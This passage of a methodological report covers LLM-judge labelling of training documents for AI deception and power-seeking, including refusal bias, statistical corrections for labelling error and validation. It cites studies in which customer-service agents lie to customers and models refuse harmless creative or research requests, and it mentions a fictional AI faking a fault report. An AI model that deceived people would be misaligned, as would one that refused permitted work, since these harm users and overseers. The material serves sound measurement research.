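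Another model can also soften a story by summarising it before the judge model sees it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with summaries from three AI browsers. On average, 34.8% of negative articles received a more neutral summary, while 8.8% of neutral articles received a more negative one. The summaries toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it. A calmer tone may suit a news summary, and it need not come from safety training.

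Losing the tone does little harm to a behaviour label as long as the summary keeps the facts, but a summariser that also drops facts is more dangerous. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes models that replaced or removed sensitive material while appearing to comply fully. If a summary of the darker Warden story left out the false fault report, even a perfect judge model would miss the deception.

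### How often do recent models refuse?

In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models about 400 books. Half were "challenged" books, meaning that people had formally asked US schools or libraries to remove or restrict them. The models refused only 30 of 40,800 requests (0.07%). They used cautionary language more often, in 44.6% of answers about the challenged books and 33.3% of answers about the others. In a labelling task, a warning does no harm if the model also gives a usable label.

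However, the prompts contained only titles and authors, so the models never had to process a violent passage. Violence is also rarely the main reason for challenging a book in the US. The result shows that models will discuss controversial books, which is easier than labelling a torture scene.

The closest evidence from models released in 2026 comes from a test of AI tools for writing interactive stories. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 rejected four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content", even after several attempts. Claude Sonnet 5, which rated the results, refused two ratings of material that another model had written for a puzzle task. So a current model can refuse even when it only has to evaluate creative work. The test wasn't designed to measure how often models refuse, and it didn't focus on violent fiction.

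Developers report low overall rates of refusing harmless requests, but the figures here are not specific to fiction. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives a rate of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Anthropic also says that Claude Fable 5.1's filters will still block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

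Small models can refuse much more often. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) used two Llama models from 2024, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, most often because they treated the descriptions of violence as too graphic. Slang and explicit language also led to refusals, although the prompts presented the task as research.

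The refusal rate was almost uncorrelated with the study's two quality measures, which compared the models' themes with those found by human coders. A team that relied on those measures would not have noticed that so much of the text was missing. The themes probably recurred often enough for the models to find them in the remaining text. But deception in a story may depend on a single passage, so a refusal there could leave the deception unlabeled.

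Explaining the purpose of a task doesn't always reduce refusals. In a forum experiment, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, four models were asked to rewrite 100 harmful requests as safe paraphrases. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave degraded or partial answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. These models are old, and a list of harmful requests is more likely to cause refusals than a story. Still, a team should test the phrase before adding it to millions of prompts. Koenitz and colleagues sometimes got past a refusal by trying again or stating that the content was fictional.

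### Refusals as missing data

Refusals distort a count when a model refuses some kinds of story more often than others. Suppose 300 of 10,000 stories show an AI misbehaving, a true prevalence of 3%. A judge model refuses 20% of those 300 stories and 1% of the other 9,700, and labels the rest correctly. It refuses 60 + 97 = 157 stories and finds misbehaviour in 240.

| What the team does with the 157 refusals | Calculation | Reported prevalence |
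|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 240 / 9,843 | 2.44% |
| Counts them as showing no misbehaviour | 240 / 10,000 | 2.40% |
| Counts them all as showing misbehaviour | 397 / 10,000 | 3.97% |

Although the model refused only 1.57% of the stories, dropping them lowers the reported prevalence by almost a fifth. Dropping refusals would be safe only if the model refused stories with and without the labeled behavior at the same rate, and a team can't check that without knowing what the refused stories contain.

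The last two rows of the table show that, if the other labels are correct, the true prevalence must lie between 2.40% and 3.97%, whatever the refused stories contain. If the model had softened its labels instead of refusing, marking those 60 stories "malfunction" and labelling all the others correctly, the team would have reported 2.40% with no sign that anything was missing.

Gaps can be much larger when refusals are common. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science questions when a second Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when the testers counted every refusal as a failure.

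The stories a model refuses to label are also likely to be the most extreme ones. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of how well models predict people's emotional reactions to images, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked pictures of severe injuries and corpses. The researchers compared all the models again without the blocked images, which made the comparison fair but left out the images likely to provoke the strongest reactions. Similarly, a team that trained a model only on stories its judge had agreed to label would be testing a milder set of stories than the corpus contains.

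### What to do with refused stories

Logging every refusal is the easiest remedy, and it lets a team calculate the limits above. Blocks can be logged from the response code, but refusals in ordinary text are harder to identify. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) used a list of common phrases and a small judge model to detect them. When people checked 500 of the flagged responses, they found that 27.2% contained a real answer. Partial refusals are even harder to identify. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reported 97% agreement on full refusals but only 49% on partial ones.

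Researchers can avoid most of this difficulty by treating any answer other than a single permitted label as missing. A looser rule can turn a refusal into a label. When Kotte's software couldn't read a label from the end of a model's reasoning, it used the last valid label mentioned. Under that rule, "I can't say whether this shows deception" could count as "deception". Even a perfect log of refusals doesn't show what the refused stories contain or which labels were softened.

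**Sending refused stories to people** supplies the missing labels. Coders could read all 157 refused stories in the example and recover the true prevalence of 3%. If they instead read a random sample of 50 and found misbehaviour in 19, the team could estimate the prevalence at 3.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.8% to 3.2%. Sampling is the only realistic option for a large corpus, because at the same rate a model would refuse 785,000 of 50 million documents.

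Human coding of such text is slow and unpleasant. Zhu and colleagues' three coders coded the interviews that the models often refused, but they spent an average of 12 hours each. *HateBuffer* (2025) notes that offensive text can have lasting emotional effects, and describes a tool that rewrites it in milder words for content moderators. But coders couldn't rely on a rewritten story, because it might lack the evidence they need. Even with the original, they could disagree about what it shows.

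**Using another model** is faster. Anthropic's system can automatically retry a blocked request on a different Claude model, and the response names the model that answered. But the second model may apply a different standard to the stories most likely to show misbehaviour. If it recognised misbehaviour in only half of the 60 refused cases, the reported prevalence would be 2.70%. A team can compare the two models on stories that both will label, but those stories may be milder than the refused ones. Running an open model on the team's own computers avoids the provider's filter, but not refusals that the model learned in training. Zhu and colleagues' Llama models ran on university servers and still refused 44% of requests.

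**Training a small classifier** removes refusals, because it can only output the labels it was trained to give. In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) trained such classifiers to predict whether a piece of fan fiction needed a violence warning, using the warnings writers had chosen for their own stories. F1 scores ranged from 0.585 to 0.798. Deception would probably be harder to classify, since a classifier can learn a lot about violence from individual words. Fan fiction writers also don't routinely label their stories for AI deception, so the labels would have to come from human coders or a judge model. If a judge model supplied them, its refusals would leave the darkest stories out of the training data, and the classifier could copy the judge's softened labels.

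## How do labelling errors distort the measured share of each label?

Even if a judge model labels every document, its errors can make AI deception look almost three times as common as it is. Suppose 1% of the documents in a corpus show an AI deceiving someone. The judge flags 90% of those documents (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of the others (its false-positive rate). Out of 100,000 documents, it correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1,980 of the other 99,000. The measured share is therefore 2.88%, and only 31% of the flagged documents show deception.

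As a formula:

observed share = (sensitivity × prevalence) + (false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If 1% of documents are deceptive, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will produce a measured share of (0.90 × 0.01) + (0.02 × 0.99) = 0.0288, or 2.88%. When a label is this rare, false positives cause most of the error. A judge that caught every deceptive document but had the same false-positive rate would produce a measured share of 2.98%, which is even further from the true 1%. Cutting the first judge's false-positive rate to 0.2% would bring the measured share down to 1.10%.

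Missed documents and false alarms can cancel out, as Zephyr's did on hate speech, but with these error rates they do so only when the prevalence is 16.7%. The errors also shrink differences between corpora. If deception were twice as common in a second corpus, at 2%, the judge would label 3.76% of its documents deceptive, and the measured share would be only 31% higher than in the first corpus instead of 100% higher.

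*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules, using a language model to label a new sample every day. It works through an even rarer case, in which a true share of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of the flagged items false alarms. These figures are hypothetical because Pinterest keeps its real ones confidential. This risk is why the company writes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, as long as the model still catches enough violations.

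When experts at Pinterest review false alarms, they usually find borderline material rather than harmless posts. The same is probably true of false alarms for AI deception. A judge is much more likely to wrongly flag a story about a malfunctioning robot than a recipe, so its false-positive rate depends on what the corpus contains.

### Recovering the true share

A team that knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to find the prevalence:

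prevalence = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, the correction gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the true share of 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models.

The set of documents used to measure the error rates doesn't need to contain the same share of deceptive documents as the corpus, so a team can add extra deceptive documents to measure sensitivity. In a test reported in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the correction stayed almost unbiased when the share of positive cases in the checking set differed from the share in the data being measured.

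The error rates do have to match, and they may differ between kinds of text. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% on both research papers and fiction, but a higher false-positive rate on papers because it often mistakes a discussion of deception for an example of it. The team measures a single false-positive rate of 2% on a mixture of papers and fiction.

| | Research papers | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
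| True prevalence | 1% | 2% |
| True false-positive rate | 4% | 1% |
| Share the judge reports | 4.86% | 2.78% |
| Corrected with the mixed rate of 2% | 3.25% | 0.89% |
| Corrected with each group's own rate | 1% | 2% |

Correcting with the mixed rate makes deception appear more than three times as common in papers as in fiction, when it is really half as common. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data. Judge models marked two models' answers to biology questions and could tell right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

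The correction also fails when the team measures the error rates on too few documents. A random sample of 500 documents would contain about 495 without deception, and the judge would wrongly flag about 10 of them. Ten errors in 495 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1.1% to 3.7%. The formula gives a prevalence of 2.0% at the lower rate and a negative prevalence at the higher one, even if the team knows the sensitivity exactly.

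Impossible results like this occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one false-positive rate was estimated from only three human-labelled items, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores exceeded 100%. These errors are easy to spot, but a corrected prevalence of 2.0% would look reasonable even if it were twice the true figure.

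A sample that is large enough for a common label can be far too small for a rare one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on 65,704 pairs of points from scientific reviews, which GPT-5.4 had labelled similar or not similar. The researchers estimated its false-positive rate at 3.2%, from 3 errors in 94 pairs, and included the uncertainty in that rate in their intervals. An estimate based on three errors would be almost useless for a label that applies to 1% of documents.

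If a judge finds no cases of a label, no correction can recover the label's true share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which a judge flagged no defects, although people confirmed 23. A judge with no false positives and low sensitivity would report zero whether there were a few defects or none.

### Deception recorded as power-seeking

With several labels, a judge can also record one kind of misbehaviour as another. Suppose 300 of 10,000 documents show only deception and 100 show only covert power-seeking. The judge records 20% of the deception documents as power-seeking and 10% of the power-seeking documents as deception, and makes no other mistakes. A confusion matrix shows the results.

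| What the document shows | Recorded as deception | Recorded as power-seeking | Recorded as neither | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 240 | 60 | 0 | 300 |
| Covert power-seeking | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Reported total | 250 | 150 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The judge finds all 400 documents that show misbehaviour, but it undercounts deception by a sixth and overcounts power-seeking by half. The error is proportionally larger for power-seeking because it is the rarer label and receives mislabelled documents from a larger group. The reported totals make deception look less than twice as common as power-seeking, when it is three times as common.

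The correction works as before, but with one equation for each label. If D is the true number of deception documents and P the true number of power-seeking ones:

0.8D + 0.1P = 250

0.2D + 0.9P = 150

Solving these equations gives D = 300 and P = 100. In practice, the judge would also flag some documents that show neither, and some documents would show both. The team would then have four categories and have to estimate 12 separate error rates from human labels. There would be very few documents for estimating the error rates of rare categories.

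When a model assigns many labels at once, its totals can be far from the human ones. *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with human labels on 1,698 texts about homelessness, using 16 labels. On average, the models overstated the share of texts opposing nearby shelters or housing by 11.5 percentage points and understated the share making a factual claim by 30.5 points. Since a text could carry several labels, these figures don't show that the models swapped one label for another. The error for opposition ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4 to 27.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The models seemed to treat housing vocabulary and questions as signs of opposition. A model labelling training documents might similarly treat any AI that controls something as power-seeking.

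### Wrong conclusions from comparisons

Researchers often care less about a total than about a comparison, such as whether deceptive AIs are more common in fiction than in news. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors lead to the wrong answer. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contained more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

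One study ran each test with human labels and with labels from every combination of model and prompt. Conclusions from the model labels were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and about 50% of the time with the smallest. Each figure is the average of two error rates. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and missed or reversed the difference in 36% of the cases where the human labels showed one.

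The formula for the observed share helps explain both results. If the judge makes errors at the same rate in both groups, the observed difference between the groups shrinks and is easier to miss. If its error rates differ between the groups, the observed shares can differ even when the true shares are equal.

The 31% figure is partly due to a strict test. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong whenever its statistical significance changed, even if a tiny shift pushed it across the threshold, and errors were most common near that threshold. The models are also older than today's. Still, even accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 did so half the time. Conclusions were also no more reliable on tasks where human coders agreed more closely.

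Choosing the model and prompt after seeing the results makes this much worse. For 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference.

### Correcting a large corpus with a small human-labelled sample

A team can correct a total without estimating sensitivity or the false-positive rate at all. Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample to measure how far the judge's total is off, then applies that adjustment to the whole corpus. For a corpus of one million documents, it works like this:

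1. The judge labels every document and flags 2.88%.
2. The team draws 2,000 documents at random.
3. Coders label them without seeing the judge's labels and find deception in 20, or 1.00%.
4. The team looks up the judge's labels for the same 2,000 documents. It flagged 58 of them, or 2.90%, which is 1.90 points too many.
5. The team subtracts 1.90 points from the judge's total for the corpus, which gives 0.98%.

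This works even if the judge is badly biased, because the errors in a random sample differ from those in the corpus only by chance. If the judge wrongly flags many research papers, for example, papers will still make up about the same share of the sample as of the corpus.

Correcting the estimate for labelling errors makes its interval much wider. With a million judge labels, the uncorrected estimate has a 95% margin of ±0.03 points, but it is centred on the wrong value. The table shows approximate margins for the same 2,000 human labels, calculated with the formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

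| Method | 95% margin around a true share of 1% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.71 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.63 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.44 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | ±0.37 points |

Surprisingly, the two simple corrections do worse than ignoring the judge. Its false alarms outnumber the deceptive documents, so adding its labels at full strength adds more noise than information. The tuned version, called PPI++, gives them less weight:

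corrected share = coders' share in the sample + weight × (judge's share in the corpus − judge's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.31. Any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains.

Even so, adding a million judge labels to the human labels narrows the margin of error by only about 15%. Choosing more carefully which documents the coders read would narrow it further.

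Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues' *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), allows this. The team can give some documents a higher chance of selection, provided that it knows each document's chance and that none is zero. In a simplified version, each document starts with the judge's label, 1 or 0. If coders read the document, the team adds a correction:

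corrected value = judge's label + (coders' label − judge's label) / chance of selection

Suppose the coders read 1,000 of the 28,800 flagged documents and 1,000 of the 971,200 others. Each flagged document they read represents 28.8, so if they confirm 312 as deceptive, they would estimate about 9,000 deceptive documents in the flagged group. In the unflagged sample, they would expect to find about one deceptive document that the judge missed, which represents about 971. The two estimates add up to nearly the true total of 10,000.

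This plan would cut the margin to roughly ±0.2 points, but that figure is optimistic because the estimate depends heavily on how many missed documents the coders find. If they found three instead of one, the estimate would rise to about 11,900.

Teams can also use the corrected values to compare groups. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the automatic labels were 90% accurate, but without a correction, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

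Baumann and colleagues tested this method and a related one, confidence-driven inference. Both greatly reduced false findings, but their rate of missed real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with uncorrected labels. On average, 1,000 human labels used alone gave the lowest overall rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. Using human labels alone suits rare labels less well, because a random sample of 1,000 documents would contain only about 10 that show deception, too few to compare fiction with news. Reading more of the flagged documents is probably a better use of the coders' time.

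Estimates made with newer judges still require many human labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimated the share of news headlines containing misinformation using human labels and three current low-cost models. Its method needed 616 human labels to get an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the next best method. Some of these labels are needed to guarantee that the interval stays valid whenever the team stops labelling. An interval that wide is useful for these headlines, 55% of which contained misinformation, but it would be useless for a label that applies to 1% of documents.

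All these methods treat the coders' labels as correct. If coders excuse Warden because the narrator does, the corrected total will excuse it too.

### Votes among judge models

Taking the majority label from three judge models reduces the distortion only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Suppose 1% of documents truly show deception, and each judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the majority would wrongly flag only 0.12% of the documents without deception, and the measured share would be 1.09%. If all three made exactly the same mistakes, the measured share would be 2.88%, the same as with a single judge. If half of each judge's false alarms were shared by all three, the majority would wrongly flag at least 1% of the documents without deception, about as many documents as truly show it.

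The evidence suggests that model judges share many of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the researchers' measure, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the average judge.

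Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

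Unanimous labels can also be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This task is more like labelling a document than choosing between two answers. When all nine models agreed, they differed from the majority of 100 human annotators about 9% of the time. On one of the three datasets, the models' vote matched the human majority on 77.7% of items, while the best single model matched it on 84.2%. Many of the items were deliberately ambiguous, so models would probably disagree with humans less often on clear cases.

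A vote can still remove mistakes that only one judge makes. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, two of three models tied for the lowest false-positive rate, and a vote among all three matched that rate while catching more violations than either of the two. A vote also protects a team that doesn't know which model is best. But if all three models mistake safety papers for examples of deception, adding a fourth that makes the same mistake won't help. The human-labelled sample can correct a vote the same way it corrects a single judge, because the method only needs one label per document.

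### Biased totals and wrong individual labels

A team surveying a corpus may need only a corrected total. It can report that about 1% of documents show AI deception without knowing exactly which ones. But the correction doesn't change the labels on individual documents. In a corpus of one million, 19,800 of the 28,800 flagged documents are still false alarms, and 1,000 deceptive documents remain unflagged.

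A filter built on those labels would remove all 19,800 and keep the 1,000. That may be acceptable if the team can replace the lost text, as Tice and colleagues did, and mainly wants to remove as much misbehaviour as possible.

The false alarms do more harm in a training experiment. Suppose a team trains one model on flagged documents and another on unflagged ones to see whether deceptive AIs in the text make a model more deceptive. Only 31% of the first set shows deception, compared with 0.1% of the second. If the effect were proportional to the number of deceptive documents, the experiment would detect less than a third of it, and the team might wrongly conclude that there is no effect. If most of the false alarms were safety papers, any change in the model might also come from their topic rather than from the deception.

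Wrong labels also make good classifiers look bad. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this for medical scans. When 10% of patients had a disease and the language model that supplied the reference labels wrongly marked 10% of the healthy patients as having it, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to catch only 53% of cases. With the error rates in the deception example, a perfect classifier would appear to catch 31%. A small classifier that copied all the judge's mistakes would score 100%, so a team that compared the two using only the judge's labels would choose the worse one.

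A stricter judge would suit the training experiment better. If it flagged only the clearest cases, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 86% of the flagged documents would show deception. It would miss 4,000 of the 10,000 deceptive documents. That would be a serious fault in a filter, but it would matter much less in an experiment that needs clean examples.

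## How can a team tell whether its labels are good enough to use?

A team can tell whether its labels are good enough by deciding what it will use them for, setting a pass mark for that use, and testing the judge model once on documents that weren't used to write its prompt. The pass mark has to be specific to the use because labels that are good enough for one use may not be for another. These methods come from work on chatbot dialogues, political texts and other short documents, and they carry over to training documents much better than the scores from that work do.

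### Validation in order

1. Fix the intended use. The team should write down the use and the pass mark before it sees any results, since a corrected total can tolerate false alarms that would spoil a training experiment.
2. Pilot the codebook. Coders label a small batch separately, discuss their disagreements, revise the rules and repeat with a new batch. At least one of them should be new to the project. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook for politicians' claims of credit. Coders trained by its author reached an alpha of 0.78, but independent coders using only the published text reached about 0.43. A judge model has only the text too.
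3. Draw a sample that includes documents the model rejected, using the labels from a draft prompt. Coders who read only flagged documents can't discover what the judge missed. Refused documents form a third group.
4. Have at least two people label the sample independently, without seeing the judge's labels.
5. Freeze the prompt. The team can use part of the sample, the development set, to improve the prompt. It then fixes the prompt, codebook, model version and settings.
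6. Test once on unseen documents. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the result, it needs new documents for the next test.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) followed much the same order for a label that its model gave to about 10% of open-ended responses. Two people coded three pilot batches of 20 and revised the codebook after each. The researchers then stopped making changes, and the same two coded 200 new responses without seeing the model's labels. The model agreed more closely with the person who had turned the codebook into its prompt, so the person who writes a prompt shouldn't be the only one who checks it.

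*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) held back 200 of its 300 double-coded responses and used them only once, to compare the judge with the coders. The researchers left out responses longer than 9,000 characters to limit the coders' workload. A similar limit on training documents would leave the judge untested on long fiction, where it is most likely to miss an AI's intent.

Related documents should also stay on the same side of the split. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) kept responses from the same test case together. In a pretraining corpus, this means keeping together chapters of the same novel and near-copies of the same web page.

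### How many documents to label

The sample size depends on which error rate the team needs to know. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual formula is:

documents needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / margin²

To estimate a false-positive rate near 1% to within half a percentage point, the team needs about 1,520 documents that truly lack the label (3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005²). To estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within five points, it needs only about 140 documents that truly carry the label. But if 1% of documents carry it, the team would have to sample about 14,000 at random to find that many.

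Oversampling flagged documents reduces the coders' work. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 documents that mention AI, and a frozen judge flags 4,000 of them for strategic deception. Coders read 500 of the flagged documents and find deception in 300. They also read 1,500 of the other 96,000 and find deception in 3.

The raw share of 15% (303 out of 2,000) is far too high, so the team weights the documents as in design-based supervised learning. Each flagged document in the sample counts as 8 (4,000 / 500) and each unflagged one as 64 (96,000 / 1,500). That gives 300 × 8 + 3 × 64 = 2,592 deceptive documents, or 2.6% of the corpus.

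Choosing documents by the judge's label also makes the false-positive rate easier to estimate. The team knows exactly how many documents the judge flagged, and it estimates from the 500 it read that about 40% of those flags were wrong. The false-positive rate is therefore about 1.6%, give or take 0.2 points. The sensitivity estimate of 93% is less certain because it depends on only three missed documents, and the true figure could be from about 81% to 98%.

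### Is the judge as good as another coder?

A team that plans to replace coders with a judge model can use the alternative annotator test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three coders and 50 to 100 documents. The test works like this:

1. Leave out one coder.
2. For each document, count how many of the remaining coders agree with the judge, and how many agree with the coder left out.
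3. Work out how often the judge does at least as well as that coder, and how often the coder does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a cost allowance from the coder's figure, since human labels cost more. The judge beats the coder if its own figure is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat for every coder, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

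Suppose the judge does better than one coder on 8 of 100 documents, the coder does better on 10, and they tie on 82. The judge then does at least as well on 90% of documents and the coder on 92%. With the allowance of 0.2 that Calderon and colleagues suggest for experts, the judge's score has to be significantly above 72%, which it is. With the 0.1 they suggest for crowd workers, it has to be significantly above 82%, and the judge would narrowly fail if the comparisons with the other two coders came out the same way. In the original experiments, almost every model passed with an allowance above 0.3 and failed with one below 0.05, so a team should choose the allowance before it sees the labels.

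Rare labels cause a more serious problem. If only 2 of 100 documents show deception, a judge that never flags anything will do as well as the coders on nearly all of them and pass the test. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest giving more weight to documents with the rarer label. Each of the 2 deceptive documents would get a weight of 50 and each of the others a weight of about 1, so the two groups would count equally. But by their formula, the weighted sample would have an effective size of only about 8 documents, so the adjustment works properly only if the team also adds more deceptive documents.

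The result also depends on how the team settles disagreements between coders, because a model passes more easily when the coders are inconsistent. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), four of six models passed when the researcher used the human coders' original labels. After the researcher ruled on the disputed labels, alpha among the coders rose from 0.46 to 0.79, and no single model passed.

In large projects, different people often label different documents, which the original test handles badly. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to this case by replacing one of three human labels on each document with the judge's and checking whether disagreement rises by more than 10%. With one standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With each model's best prompt, they passed in 47%, but that figure is inflated because the researchers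 picked the best prompt after seeing the results. About 100 items were often enough, though yes-or-no labels need more. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement between people is below 0.2, because a model that labels at random can pass if agreement is low enough.

Both tests show only whether a judge could fairly substitute for another coder, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as the coders can pass.

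### A pass mark set in advance

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied whether customer-service agents lie to customers about what they are owed, and set a pass mark for judges of deception. Two people labelled 60 items, half for development and half held out until the judge's prompt was final. To pass, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 and at most 15% false positives on both sets. The paper defined "false positives" as the share of the judge's lie labels that the human coders rejected, not the share of honest dialogues that the judge wrongly flagged.

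| Judge | Kappa, development set | Kappa, held-out set | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.799 | 0.831 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.841 | 0.923 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.638 | 1.000 | No |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.601 | 0.974 | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.581 | 0.858 | No |

Thirty items are enough to detect a judge that is wrong a third of the time, but not to rank good judges. Gemini failed on the first set and got a perfect score on the second. If about half the items contained lies, one extra disagreement would lower kappa by about 0.07, so Gemini missed the passing kappa on the first set by roughly one item. Even a perfect score on 30 items is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of honest dialogues would have a 46% chance of flagging none of 15. A set this small therefore can't show whether a judge is accurate enough for a label that applies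 to 1% of documents.

The two judges that passed also weren't interchangeable. When the researchers relabelled a larger set of dialogues, Claude's deception rates differed from GPT-5.1's by 6.8 percentage points on average, more than any failing judge's did. The software counted Claude's malformed answers as "no lie", but the gap was still 5.4 points without them. All five judges still agreed on the main comparisons, for example that agents lied more when told to.

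Other pass marks would be even less suitable for rare labels. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers run human evaluations, reported a model's answers only for questions it answered with more than 75% accuracy. A judge that flagged nothing could pass that mark on a rare label.

### Repeat runs, new wording and model updates

A judge can label the same document differently from one run to the next. In the customer-service study, each judge labelled the 60 items three times. GPT-5.1 was inconsistent on one label and GPT-5.4 mini on five. Repeat runs need no human labels, but they can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

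Changes to the instructions can affect people as well as models. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave both the same altered instructions for rating offensiveness and identifying emotions. Replacing the label names or changing the number of options changed both groups' answers. Typing errors and reversed label order generally affected the five models more than the people, although reversing the order also significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings. The models were small or old, and the largest was the most stable.

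A team can test a judge's stability by reordering the options or fixing a typo, since neither should change a label. But renaming "strategic deception" as "lying" may change what people think they are labelling, so the team needs new human labels after a change like that. The team can also run the agent-swap test for bias towards AI characters at this stage.

A validation may no longer hold after the model is updated, even if the prompt stays the same. The customer-service researchers used a date-stamped version of GPT-5.1 for this reason. If a provider retires the version a team used, the team can run the new version on the old test documents and compare its labels with the human ones. If the error rates have changed, the team should recalculate any corrected totals.

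### Ambiguous documents and model mistakes

When a judge fails, the team needs to know whether a better model would help. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, estimate this with two new coders who had no part in the reference labels. These coders follow the same instructions as the model, and their errors indicate how ambiguous the task is. The formula is:

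error due to ambiguity = judge's error rate × new coders' error rate / (judge's error rate + new coders' error rate)

If the judge differs from the reference labels on 20% of documents and the new coders differ on 10%, ambiguity accounts for 6.7 points of the judge's disagreement (0.20 × 0.10 / 0.30), and the judge's own mistakes account for the other 13.3. Xu and colleagues applied this method to four educational tasks with ordered labels, treating near misses and larger errors separately. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the part due to ambiguity changed by less than one point.

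They take this as support for the method, but the formula would produce much of that stability by itself. If the new coders' error rate is 10%, cutting the judge's from 30% to 20% lowers the ambiguous part only from 7.5 to 6.7 points. The formula also doesn't measure whether the coders and the judge make mistakes on the same documents, which is more informative. If the new coders all spot Warden's lie and the judge misses it, the problem is the judge or its prompt.

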